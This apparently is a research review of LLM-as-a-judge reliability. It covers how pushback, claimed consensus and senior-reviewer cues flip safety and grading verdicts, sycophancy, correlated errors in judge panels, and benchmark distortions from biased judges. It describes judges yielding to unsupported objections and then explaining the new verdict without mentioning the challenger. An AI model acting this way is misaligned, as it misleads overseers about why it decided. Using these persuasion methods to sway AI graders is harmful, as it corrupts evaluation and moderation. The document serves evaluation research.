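The claimed consensus lost the most effectiveness when moving from difficult cases to ordinary ones, where it flipped fewer verdicts than asking the judge whether it was sure. Its strong average in the main experiment therefore depends partly on the choice of cases and tasks. The adaptive persuaders were as successful on the ordinary sample as on the difficult one. The comparison used only 100 cases from one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

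Some flips also reflect real ambiguity. In the difficult WildGuard sample, the three reviewers flipped 37.0% of verdicts on cases where human annotators had disagreed and 26.6% where they had been unanimous. It is not obviously wrong for a judge to reconsider a case on which people are divided. A human moderator who read three written arguments against a decision might well change it too, but the study had no human participants, so how often people would flip in the same test is unknown.

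The best predictor of how often verdicts on a case flipped under pressure was how evenly the nine judges' original verdicts were split, with more even splits followed by more flips. The size of the rank correlation averaged 0.59, compared with 0.42 for verdict changes on repetition and 0.37 for changes when two opposing arguments swapped places. The correlation was in the expected direction in all 84 combinations of task and level, but its size ranged from almost zero to 0.86. An operator can use the split to find cases where verdicts are likely to flip, but this requires several judges and doesn't show which of them is right.

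Whether a verdict survives one kind of challenge only weakly predicts whether it survives another. The cases that flipped after mild doubt were often different from those that flipped after a claimed consensus, with a correlation of 0.36. Testing a judge only with "Are you sure?" would miss many of the verdicts that a claimed consensus can change.

The researchers point out that most LLM judges today give a single verdict and never receive a reply. Their results matter more for systems that allow appeals, such as a moderation service where a user, or a model acting for the user, can contest a decision.

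### Who disagrees

The arguments in *Jagged Judges* make it hard to isolate the effect of the people who supposedly hold them. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* removes the arguments and varies the person. Each model plays a senior associate at an audit firm rather than grading another model's output. It estimates a figure in a fictional company's accounts and is then told that somebody considers the estimate too high or too low. It is also told that "no further information or documents are provided", so it learns only who disagrees and in which direction.

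In one case, a company has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, while the audit team estimates that it needs between $1.9 million and $2 million. When the models received only management's explanation, they gave estimates at or near the team's figure. When they also received three supporting documents, most moved a substantial part of the way towards the company's figure, so they did respond to evidence.

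The challenge then came from the partner in charge of the audit, a peer on the team, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The control was a neutral message that only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate. The table covers six of the twelve model settings. Each pair of numbers shows the share of estimates that changed, first when the challenger called them too high and then when the challenger called them too low.

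| Model | Neutral message | Partner | Peer | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (low effort) | 3% | 0% / 36% | 0% / 22% | 0% / 25% | 0% / 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% / 44% | 14% / 33% | 6% / 17% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% / 100% | 6% / 0% | 14% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 94% / 100% | 56% / 81% | 64% / 81% | 42% / 33% |
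| Gemma 4 31B (no reasoning) | 0% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 97% | 94% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

GPT-6 Astra rarely changed its estimates, whoever disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always changed its estimate when the partner disagreed, but did so for the peer and the outside reviewer only about as often as after the neutral message. Gemma 4 changed its estimates when anyone except the client disagreed. The neutral control is essential for interpreting the results of Claude Haiku 5.5, which changed a quarter of its estimates when nobody had disagreed, and even more so for Qwen3.8-27B, which changed at least 40%.

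The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 moved almost only upwards, towards the more cautious figure. An operator who tested them only with the message "too high" would conclude that they resist pressure. The other models, apart from Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, generally moved in both directions.

The company benefits from a smaller reserve, so a CFO who calls the estimate too low is arguing against the company's interest. If the models discounted the CFO's opinion because the company stood to gain, they should have given it more weight in this case. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored it completely. They may instead follow the auditing rule that a client's opinion isn't evidence, whether or not it favors the client. Gemma 4 with reasoning was the main exception and accepted this challenge every time.

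Hinting at a reward made the models less compliant. When the partner mentioned a promotion or the CFO mentioned a job, the models changed their estimates less and escalated the matter more often than when the same person added a remark about meetings or schedules. The hints also praised the model's work, which may partly explain why the estimates changed less.

When a model revised its estimate, its explanation usually derived the new figure from the case. Only a minority of explanations mentioned the challenger, so someone who read only the final explanation would often not know that an unsupported objection had prompted the change.

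The experiment has no correct estimate, so it measures how much estimates change, not how accurate they are. It also covers only one fictional client and one challenge per conversation. It shows that the speaker's identity can matter a great deal, but the ranking of speakers may differ for a model that grades essays or moderates posts.

### Sycophancy as an explanation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to abandon its own answer and agree with the user. The usual explanation is that developers ask people, or models that imitate them, to choose between replies, and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Jagged Judges* cites work by Sharma and colleagues that traces sycophancy to such preference data. It also cites the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, in which asking "Are you sure?" once lowered accuracy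 by 5% to 25%.

This explanation fits the results for mild doubt. The question "Are you sure?" gives no argument and doesn't report what others think, but when judges chose between two options, it changed 14% of verdicts on the first turn, more than repetition usually does. The question follows right and wrong verdicts alike, so it isn't evidence of an error, though a judge could reasonably take it as a hint of one.

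Sycophancy alone can't explain the audit results. Every challenge was a message reporting what somebody else thought. A model that simply agrees with whoever writes to it should react similarly to the partner and the CFO, but most of the models clearly distinguished between them. They also yielded less when the message included a personal reward. Apart from any general habit of agreeing, the models may have learned in training whom to defer to in a professional role.

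None of these experiments compares the same model before and after preference training, so they can't show how much of the yielding that training causes. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* cites earlier work in which preference training amplified sycophancy, while larger model size and training for reasoning reduced it. In its own experiments, though, Gemma 4 moved further under the partner's challenge with reasoning on than off, and varying reasoning effort across three levels made little difference to GPT-6 Sol's pattern. The advantage of the reasoning judges in *Jagged Judges* may not generalize, then.

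Training a model to stand firm is also risky. Another study cited in the audit paper found that suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at updating on real evidence. A judge that ignored every objection would keep its mistaken verdicts under pressure as well as its correct ones.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

When the instructions included a claim about what the majority thought, the 2026 judges changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance. When three reviewers objected after the verdict, 22% to 32% of verdicts flipped on the first turn. Several differences between the experiments help explain the gap.

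Pushback always contradicts the judge, but the line in the instructions sometimes matched the judge's own choice, because it always favoured the worse answer and the judge had sometimes chosen that answer anyway. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on about 80% of these pairs, so the claimed majority opposed it only on those. Its 6 changes per 100 verdicts therefore correspond to 7 or 8 per 100 verdicts that the majority opposed.

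The choice of cases matters more. On the ordinary WildGuard sample, the three reviewers flipped only 16% of verdicts, even after repeating their objection for up to ten turns. Judging by the difficult sample, around 6% might have changed anyway if the judge had simply been asked again, which would leave roughly 10% due to the reviewers. This is much closer to the result for claimed majorities, and the reviewers also supplied arguments. The two experiments used different judges and tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

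Timing probably matters too. Three of the models in the audit experiment also served as judges in the retest by Lukassen and colleagues. In the retest, a claimed majority changed 6 more of Claude Sonnet 5.5's verdicts per 100 than chance would. In the audit experiment, Sonnet had already given an estimate when its partner objected, and it changed that estimate in at least 75% of cases, even though the partner gave no reasons. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the majority changed 3 more verdicts per 100 than chance would, and the partner's objection changed the estimate in over 90% of cases. Old models, difficult cases and written arguments can't account for this.

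When someone objects to a model's existing answer, the model is being asked to reconsider, and it may take that request as a sign that the answer was wrong. The line about a majority in the instructions doesn't include such a request, so a judge can read it as background. The objector's authority also matters, since Sonnet hardly reacted when the objection came from a peer.

Some of the contrast arises because a dollar estimate can move slightly, while a choice between two answers changes only when the judge's preference crosses the midpoint. Sonnet's estimates moved on average by 20% to 30% of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's, and a shift of that size might not reverse a choice between A and B. A judge can therefore move towards the majority without changing its verdict, and the typed decision models' probabilities show such shifts. With a claimed majority, the median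 model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts.

None of the three studies isolated the effect of timing. That would require giving the same judge the same cases and the same bare claim, once before the verdict and once after it, with a neutral request to reconsider as the control.

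## Panels of judges, and what their agreement shows

An operator who doesn't trust a single judge can ask several and take a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this approach. If each voter is right more often than wrong, and the voters' mistakes are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and larger panels do better still. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of cases, and five in 94%.

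Both conditions can fail. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right in 35% of cases, so voting lowers accuracy. If all the judges make the same mistakes, voting doesn't change the verdicts, however accurate each judge is.

### Four votes out of six

Hu and Qu tested what a shared social cue does to a panel of six reviewers, which flags an item as unsafe when at least four of them vote to flag it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags a harmless item with probability p, independently of the others. The panel's false-alarm rate is then

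P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

There are 15 ways to choose which four of the six reviewers vote to flag, and 6 ways to choose which five do. The reviewers' average false-alarm rate was 56.5% when the peers in the message said nothing and 87.5% when they asserted the wrong label.

- At p = 0.565, P = 0.289 + 0.150 + 0.033 = 0.47.
- At p = 0.875, P = 0.137 + 0.385 + 0.449 = 0.97.

At an error rate of 56.5%, the panel does better than a single reviewer only because a 3–3 tie counts as "safe". The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, even though these reviewers are wrong more often than right. At this error rate, 30% of harmless items would end in a tie, and if half of the ties counted as flags, the panel's error rate would be 62%. A panel may look better than its members because of how it handles ties.

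### One message to six reviewers

Hu and Qu took 200 items from each of six safety datasets, which cover harmful requests and replies, everyday moral choices, toxic dialogue, and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The reviewers were two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Each model judged an item alone, then again after a message listing six peers' responses. In the control condition, all six peers abstained.

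| Harmless items flagged | Average reviewer | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Peers assert "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column uses each reviewer's own error rate instead of the average, so it differs from the 47% and 97% above. For example, six rates that average 87.5% could be five of 100% and one of 25%, and the panel would then always have its four votes. The actual rates were roughly like this, since only Qwen2.5-32B mostly resisted the claim that an item was unsafe. So the vote failed because the message raised nearly every reviewer's error rate. When the reviewers worked alone, their error rates were much lower, but they tended to make errors on the same items, so the panel flagged 21.6% of harmless items instead of the expected 8.6%.

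The silent message, which mentioned peers without giving their views and asked for a second verdict, was enough to raise the average reviewer's false-alarm rate by 20 points and double the panel's. In the three datasets for which Hu and Qu give figures by reviewer, OLMo-2-7B called all 1,800 cases unsafe after this message, and gemma-2-9B called all but 24 unsafe. These two reviewers supplied half of the votes needed for a flag without distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones. The cause may be the mention of peers or simply the second request for a verdict, and the experiment can't separate them.

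The control isolates the effect of the peers' message as a whole, but it doesn't separate the social pressure from the effect of seeing an answer. An unattributed line such as "The answer is A" might also have swayed some reviewers.

### Pushes towards "unsafe" and towards "safe"

On harmful items, the wrong message was that the item was safe. It raised the average reviewer's miss rate from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Hu and Qu also looked at cases where the message contradicted the verdict a reviewer had given when its peers were silent. Reviewers switched to "unsafe" in 75.3% of the cases where the message was "unsafe", and to "safe" in 16.8% of the cases where it was "safe".

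| Reviewer | Adopted "unsafe" | Adopted "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11% | 17% |
| gemma-2-9B | 100% (24 cases) | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | no cases | 0% |

The overall gap is partly due to the two reviewers that flagged almost everything. They account for 44% of the cases in which the message said "safe", and for less than 1% of the others. Without them, the adoption rate is 30% in the "safe" cases and 75% in the others. This is still a clear preference for caution, but the table shows that it comes from Llama and Mistral, not from all the models.

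### More peers, a senior reviewer and newer models

The effect grew with the number of peers who asserted the wrong label. Qwen2.5-7B changed 6% of its correct "safe" verdicts when no peer did so, 29% with one, 52% with four and 91% with six. Llama-3.1-8B went from 44% to 78% with one peer and reached 100% with three. The other two reviewers in this test changed nearly all their verdicts even with no wrong peers, so their rates had little room to rise. For Mistral-7B, this is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, where wrong peers raised its false-alarm rate on one of the same datasets by 78 points over the silent control, which means the control rate was at most 22%.

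Reviewers were no less likely to change their verdicts on clear cases. They changed 85.7% of their verdicts on harmless items they had rated 0 out of 10 for severity, compared with 65.0% on those they had rated higher. This difference could partly reflect which reviewers give zeros, since they may use the scale differently.

In another condition, a single "senior reviewer" wrote that a harmful item was safe and that they had checked it carefully. This reversed 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts, 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's, and about a third each of gemma-2-9B's and Qwen2.5-32B's, but none of Mistral-7B's or OLMo-2-7B's. If these changes were independent and all six models had been right beforehand, at least three would now vote "safe" on about 44% of harmful items, and the panel would miss them. One senior reviewer could therefore reduce the panel's detection of harm far more than six peers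 did. The models that changed their verdicts were nearly as confident in the new label as in the old one, so an operator watching for a drop in confidence would notice little.

Most of these models are small and date from 2023 to early 2025. Hu and Qu also gave four OpenAI models about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. With six wrong peers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed all its "safe" verdicts, GPT-4o mini changed 78% to 95%, GPT-4.1 mini 8% to 20%, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, 12% to 58%. The OpenAI models therefore share the weakness to wrong peers, at least in part, and the newest isn't the most resistant. With silent peers, the control, they changed fewer than 10% in every case, so they don't share the other models' strong reaction to it.

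Asking the reviewer to reconsider restored only some of the verdicts it had changed. In Hu and Qu's test, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 44% of its changed verdicts when told to think independently, 28% when told it was accountable for its answer, and 19% with a control prompt of the same kind. The ranking of the three prompts varied between datasets, so none of them is a reliable fix.

### How many votes a panel is worth

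Even without a shared message, judges tend to fail on the same items. Researchers summarize this overlap as the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be equally reliable. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations with a correlation of 0.36 were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 1 / 0.36 = 2.8.

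Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The nine judges were all right on 290 items and all wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item. If they chose the same wrong label each time, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a 10–0 vote by its judges is equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

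Judges from different makers are less correlated than judges from the same maker, but they are still not independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 between judges of different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their random training seed, and an average of 0.24 for different models.

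Some of this correlation may come from the answer key. If the key is wrong about an item, every judge that gets it right counts as mistaken, and the judges appear to share an error. The effective number of votes then understates the panel's value.

A panel can also be worth only a few independent votes and still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that how much a vote adds depends on the candidate judges. It tested 16 small open models that checked answers against a reference solution, then formed every possible panel of three from the five best. The best panel was right in 89.61% of cases and the best single judge in 89.55%, so two additional judges added almost nothing.

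When a panel splits, the minority's verdict is worth checking. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models answered benchmark questions and discussed them, and the minority had the correct answer in about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed. These models were solving problems rather than grading, but the result shows how often a majority vote can discard a correct answer.

### Do judges agree because they see the same polish?

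The correlation between judges' errors can be measured only where the right answer is known. For essays or business plans, operators often treat agreement between judges as evidence that their scores are sound. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that such agreement is often shallow because the judges react to the same surface features, such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone.

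The best example is a pitch deck for a tutoring company in China, which forecast rapid growth in after-school tutoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3, with praise for its structure and projections. Neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

Song and colleagues then had the judges write their own scoring criteria in a procedure called MERG. Each judge first lists what an expert would know about the task and the biases it might show. It turns these lists into criteria, then scores the text, quoting passages as evidence. The procedure helped Claude and GPT-5.1 find the flaw in the pitch deck. Claude's score fell to 6.5, and it now cited the ban and errors in the projections. GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. Gemini stayed at 9.9 and credited the deck with turning the policy into an advantage.

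As evidence for the general claim, Song and colleagues collected 105,600 evaluations by these three judges of texts that 32 models wrote for 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts had a correlation of 0.72. Song and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the consensus is illusory. But averaging over 100 texts cancels random differences between judges, so a gap would appear even if all three read for substance. The gap does show that agreement about models is weak evidence of agreement on a single text.

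Song and colleagues also tested how much agreement depends on shared criteria, using texts from two of the models. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the average correlation was 0.24. When the judges shared only the names of five dimensions, such as "style" and "structure", it was 0.62. Song and colleagues divide the difference between the two correlations by the higher one and conclude that the shared structure accounts for 62% of the agreement.

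The agreement is still real. If one judge scores a horror story for its atmosphere and another for its psychological ambiguity, their scores should differ even if both are excellent readers. A shared rubric makes judges score the same qualities, which is its purpose. The same problem affects the main experiment, where agreement fell by 0.14 to 0.22 under MERG. The judges had gained new knowledge and different criteria at the same time, and either could explain the fall.

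Song and colleagues reply that noise alone would have lowered agreement everywhere, but agreement rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, and fell by 0.06 for literature. These figures support the idea that expert knowledge gives judges common standards where such standards exist. However, they are hard to reconcile with the overall fall, because agreement fell by no more than 0.06 in any of the five subject areas the paper describes.

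The study has no human ratings, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show which scores were more accurate. The pitch deck example shows that judges can agree on a high score while overlooking a fatal flaw, but it is unknown how often this happens when they agree. Scoring the same deck in plain text, with and without the banned business model, would be a more direct test.

### Agreement with people

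A small legal study by Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, includes human ratings for 22 cases. GPT-5.4 assessed recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then compared its reasoning with the court's. The raters noted whether each of the four steps of the legal test was present, how comprehensive it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and how concise the whole assessment was.

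The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.

| | Among LLM judges | Among law students |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Conciseness | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The judges agreed with each other on comprehensiveness far more than the students did, but each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern shared by models rather than with human judgment.

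The students' comprehensiveness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their alpha is low because it corrects for chance, and chance alone would produce a lot of agreement when most scores are 4s and 5s. Noise in the students' scores also limits how well any judge could match them. If the average correlation between two students was about 0.09, the reliability of the three students' average is 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect judge of what the students had in common could then reach a correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48, with that average. GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks much better against this limit, but Claude's 0.16 is still low.

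The judges and the students agreed on coarser questions. In 96% to 98% of cases, they gave the same answer about whether a step was present, and both groups ranked the same prompts first, second and third for GPT-5.4. But the students found the most serious gaps in the last step, which weighs whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society, and the judges rated that step more generously than the students did. A model can easily produce a section on necessity, but judging whether it weighs the right things is much harder. The judges' higher ratings would fit a preference for form over substance, but the study didn't test this by varying the form.

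### Debate between judges

Judges can read each other's reasons and revise their verdicts instead of voting separately. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), the 2024 system ChatEval gave several models different roles and let them discuss an answer, which improved the correlation with human ratings by 10% to 16% over a single judge. Discussion also helped models answer questions, not just grade answers. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), models were more accurate after one exchange of feedback in 19 of 21 settings.

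Debate can also make verdicts easier to change. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired a judge with a critic whose instructions encouraged it to disagree. They then added a cue to the prompt, such as a claim that most people preferred one of the answers, and counted the verdicts that stayed the same. GPT-4o mini kept 74% of its verdicts when it judged alone, 66% after one round with a copy of itself as the critic, and 70% after three. For DeepSeek-V3, the share fell from 69% to 64%. Changing the order of the answers, padding one of them and asking the judge to reason first also changed more verdicts after a debate than when the judge worked alone.

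Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their figures don't quite establish this. The researchers don't subtract the verdicts that change when the same debate runs twice, and a critic that looks for objections could make any verdict less repeatable.

The choice of critic made a large difference. When Ma and colleagues used a critic modified so that answer order could not affect it, GPT-4o mini kept 83% of its verdicts on one dataset after the answers were swapped, compared with 79% when it judged alone and 65% with a copy of itself as critic. On the other dataset, Llama-3.3-70B did slightly worse with the modified critic than without debate. In a different arrangement, another model read the verdicts of several judges, then chose one or wrote its own, and was about as consistent as a single judge.

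Laddha and colleagues found no benefit from debate for simple right-or-wrong verdicts. None of their debates between three small models was more accurate than its strongest member alone, and the best debate between different models was 3.3 points less accurate. They suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that had been right. Open-ended answers like those ChatEval graded have more aspects that judges can inform each other about.

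*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how such mistakes spread. The judges read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and decided which of two statements about a little-known technology was true. The researchers had given some judges a correct belief about the topic and others a false one, so that each panel was split 2–1 or 4–3. The panel then discussed the question for three rounds.

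| Panel | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, consensus required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, no consensus required | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from several models, no consensus required | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than those in the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, 25% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges and 5% of majority judges changed. Minority judges also gave up correct beliefs more often than false ones. In panels of seven copies, 16.5% of the minority judges who had been given the correct belief moved to the wrong side, while only 8.6% of those given the false belief moved to the right one.

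In panels that mixed several models, the pattern reversed: 11.1% moved to the wrong side and 27.8% to the right one. Carro and colleagues attribute this to diversity. But the mixed panels also included stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were more accurate before the discussion, so stronger judges making better arguments could explain some of the gain. Comparing the mixed panels with one made up only of the strongest of these models would show how much diversity adds.

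## How a biased judge changes benchmark results

A benchmark score is often the share of a model's answers that an LLM judge, or a panel of judges, accepts. A judge that makes many mistakes can still rank models correctly if it makes them equally often for every model, but if it makes them more often for one model than for another, it can rank the worse model higher.

### From verdicts to a score

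Suppose a model answers a share θ of the questions correctly. The judge accepts a share s of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, so f is the false-positive rate. The measured accuracy is then

m = s·θ + f·(1 − θ)

Model A is right 60% of the time. Its errors are polished, and the judge accepts 25% of them. Model B is right 65% of the time, and the judge accepts only 5% of its errors. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either model.

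- A: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.10 = 67%
- B: 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.6175 + 0.0175 = 63.5%

The better model comes second. The table compares this result with what happens when the judge is equally lenient towards both models.

| | Model A | Model B | B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Judge accepts 25% of A's errors and 5% of B's | 67% | 63.5% | −3.5 |
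| Judge accepts 25% of errors from both | 67% | 70.5% | +3.5 |
| Judge accepts 5% of errors from both | 59% | 63.5% | +4.5 |

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The reversal therefore comes from the difference in leniency. That difference need not be large, since A would overtake B once the judge accepted more than about 16% of A's errors.

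A longer test makes the wrong order look certain. With 1,000 questions, A's lead of 3.5 points has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so a careful reader would call it a tie. With 10,000 questions, the margin is 1.3 points, so the same reader would conclude that A is better.

A judge can also overrate one model and underrate the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overrates a model whose true accuracy is below f / (f + 1 − s) and underrates a model whose true accuracy is above it. This threshold is 83% for A and 50% for B, so the judge overrates A by 7 points and underrates B by 1.5.

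### A reversal on a biology test

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked each response correct or incorrect.

| Subject | Gemma 3's true lead (points) | Lead according to Mistral Large | Lead according to Gemma 4 31B |
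|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |

In all four cases, the 95% interval around Qwen's judged lead excludes zero, so each would have looked like a clear win. A bias toward the judge's own model family can't be the reason, because Gemma 4 also marked down its own predecessor.

In biology, Mistral Large accepted Gemma 3's right answers only 9 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with a gap of 38 points for Qwen's answers. Gemma 4 was a better judge, with gaps of 18 points for Gemma 3 and 53 for Qwen. Both judges accepted an especially large share of Gemma 3's wrong answers, which should have raised its score. They still underrated it, so they must have rejected more right answers than they accepted wrong ones. The reversal therefore can't be explained by polished errors earning credit, as in the example of A and B. In both cases,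 though, the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler's other subjects show similar but more mixed results, so biology is probably an extreme case.

### Analyses that judges like and experts don't

Testing a judge on open-ended work requires comparing it with people who know the subject. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, did this for analyses of document collections in machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, totalling 758 documents. A model wrote one set of analyses from a single prompt and the other from a pipeline of structured prompts, which told it to identify hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

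Judges from three model families scored the structured analyses higher. Across the three subjects, the gains ranged from 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2, and 7.6% to 26.9% with GLM-5, an open-weight model. To check whether the scoring rubric was responsible, the researchers asked models from two families to choose between the analyses without any criteria. The models chose the structured version 96.2% of the time.

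Four experts then compared the analyses without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and closer to the facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The structured version's largest gain in the LLM judges' scores had been for making assumptions explicit, but the experts who preferred the single-prompt version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

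Leaving out the undecided expert, one of three experts preferred the structured version, a sample too small to show much about experts in general. The 95% interval for the share who would prefer it runs from 1% to 91%, so experts are unlikely to share the judges' near-unanimous preference, but a clear majority of them could still favor the structured version. The sample is also too small to distinguish differences between fields from differences in personal taste.

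The study tested judges from three model families, too few to establish its conclusion that any AI judge will mistake a field's common knowledge for insight. The structured analyses also differ from the others in both claims and layout, so the judges' preference for them isn't purely a preference for form. A newcomer to hand surgery might well learn more from an analysis that spells out what surgeons take for granted. The judges' scores are misleading mainly when a benchmark presents them as a measure of usefulness to experts.

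*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) found the opposite pattern in human essays. Some participants were given prompts that made them reflect on their work with an AI assistant as they wrote. Human raters who saw the formatted essays found a larger advantage for this group than the LLM judge did, which is some evidence that the judge doesn't inflate scores for structure. But the judge also used a narrower range of scores than the humans (a calibration slope of 0.375, where 1 would mean no compression), and that alone could make any advantage look smaller. The human ratings aren't a neutral standard either, because they partly reflect presentation.

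### Judging conversation by its style

LLM judges disagreed with humans more in a study of conversations among several speakers, each with their own personality and aims. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports that judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with human judgments at a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.17. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common options, these values would mean agreement in about 56% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

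Samanta and colleagues then ran controlled tests to find the cause. The judges could detect extreme changes of topic, but they preferred lines written in the style of a chat assistant to natural dialogue. The researchers concluded that the judges act as "style classifiers". This is slightly too strong, since a judge that responded only to style wouldn't detect a change of topic. The results are consistent with judges that detect gross failures of substance and otherwise decide by style.

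As in the legal study, disagreement among the humans may explain part of their low agreement with the judges. The judges' preference for assistant-style lines is more informative than the kappa because it shows the direction of their bias. On a benchmark graded this way, a system whose characters talk like people would lose to one whose characters talk like AI assistants. The bias would favor the same system on every question, so adding questions wouldn't correct the ranking.

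### How much of a verdict the rubric explains

Many benchmarks give the judge a rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rubric determines the results on Arena-Hard Auto, the pairwise benchmark of 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge rates each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

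Their first measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the five ratings can predict. They fit the regression

verdict = β₀ + β₁·correctness + β₂·completeness + β₃·safety + β₄·conciseness + β₅·style + error

and a second version that adds squares and products of the ratings, and use whichever predicts better. A judge whose verdicts follow entirely from its ratings in this way would score 100%. The table shows the share left unexplained.

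| Judge | Variation the rubric leaves unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

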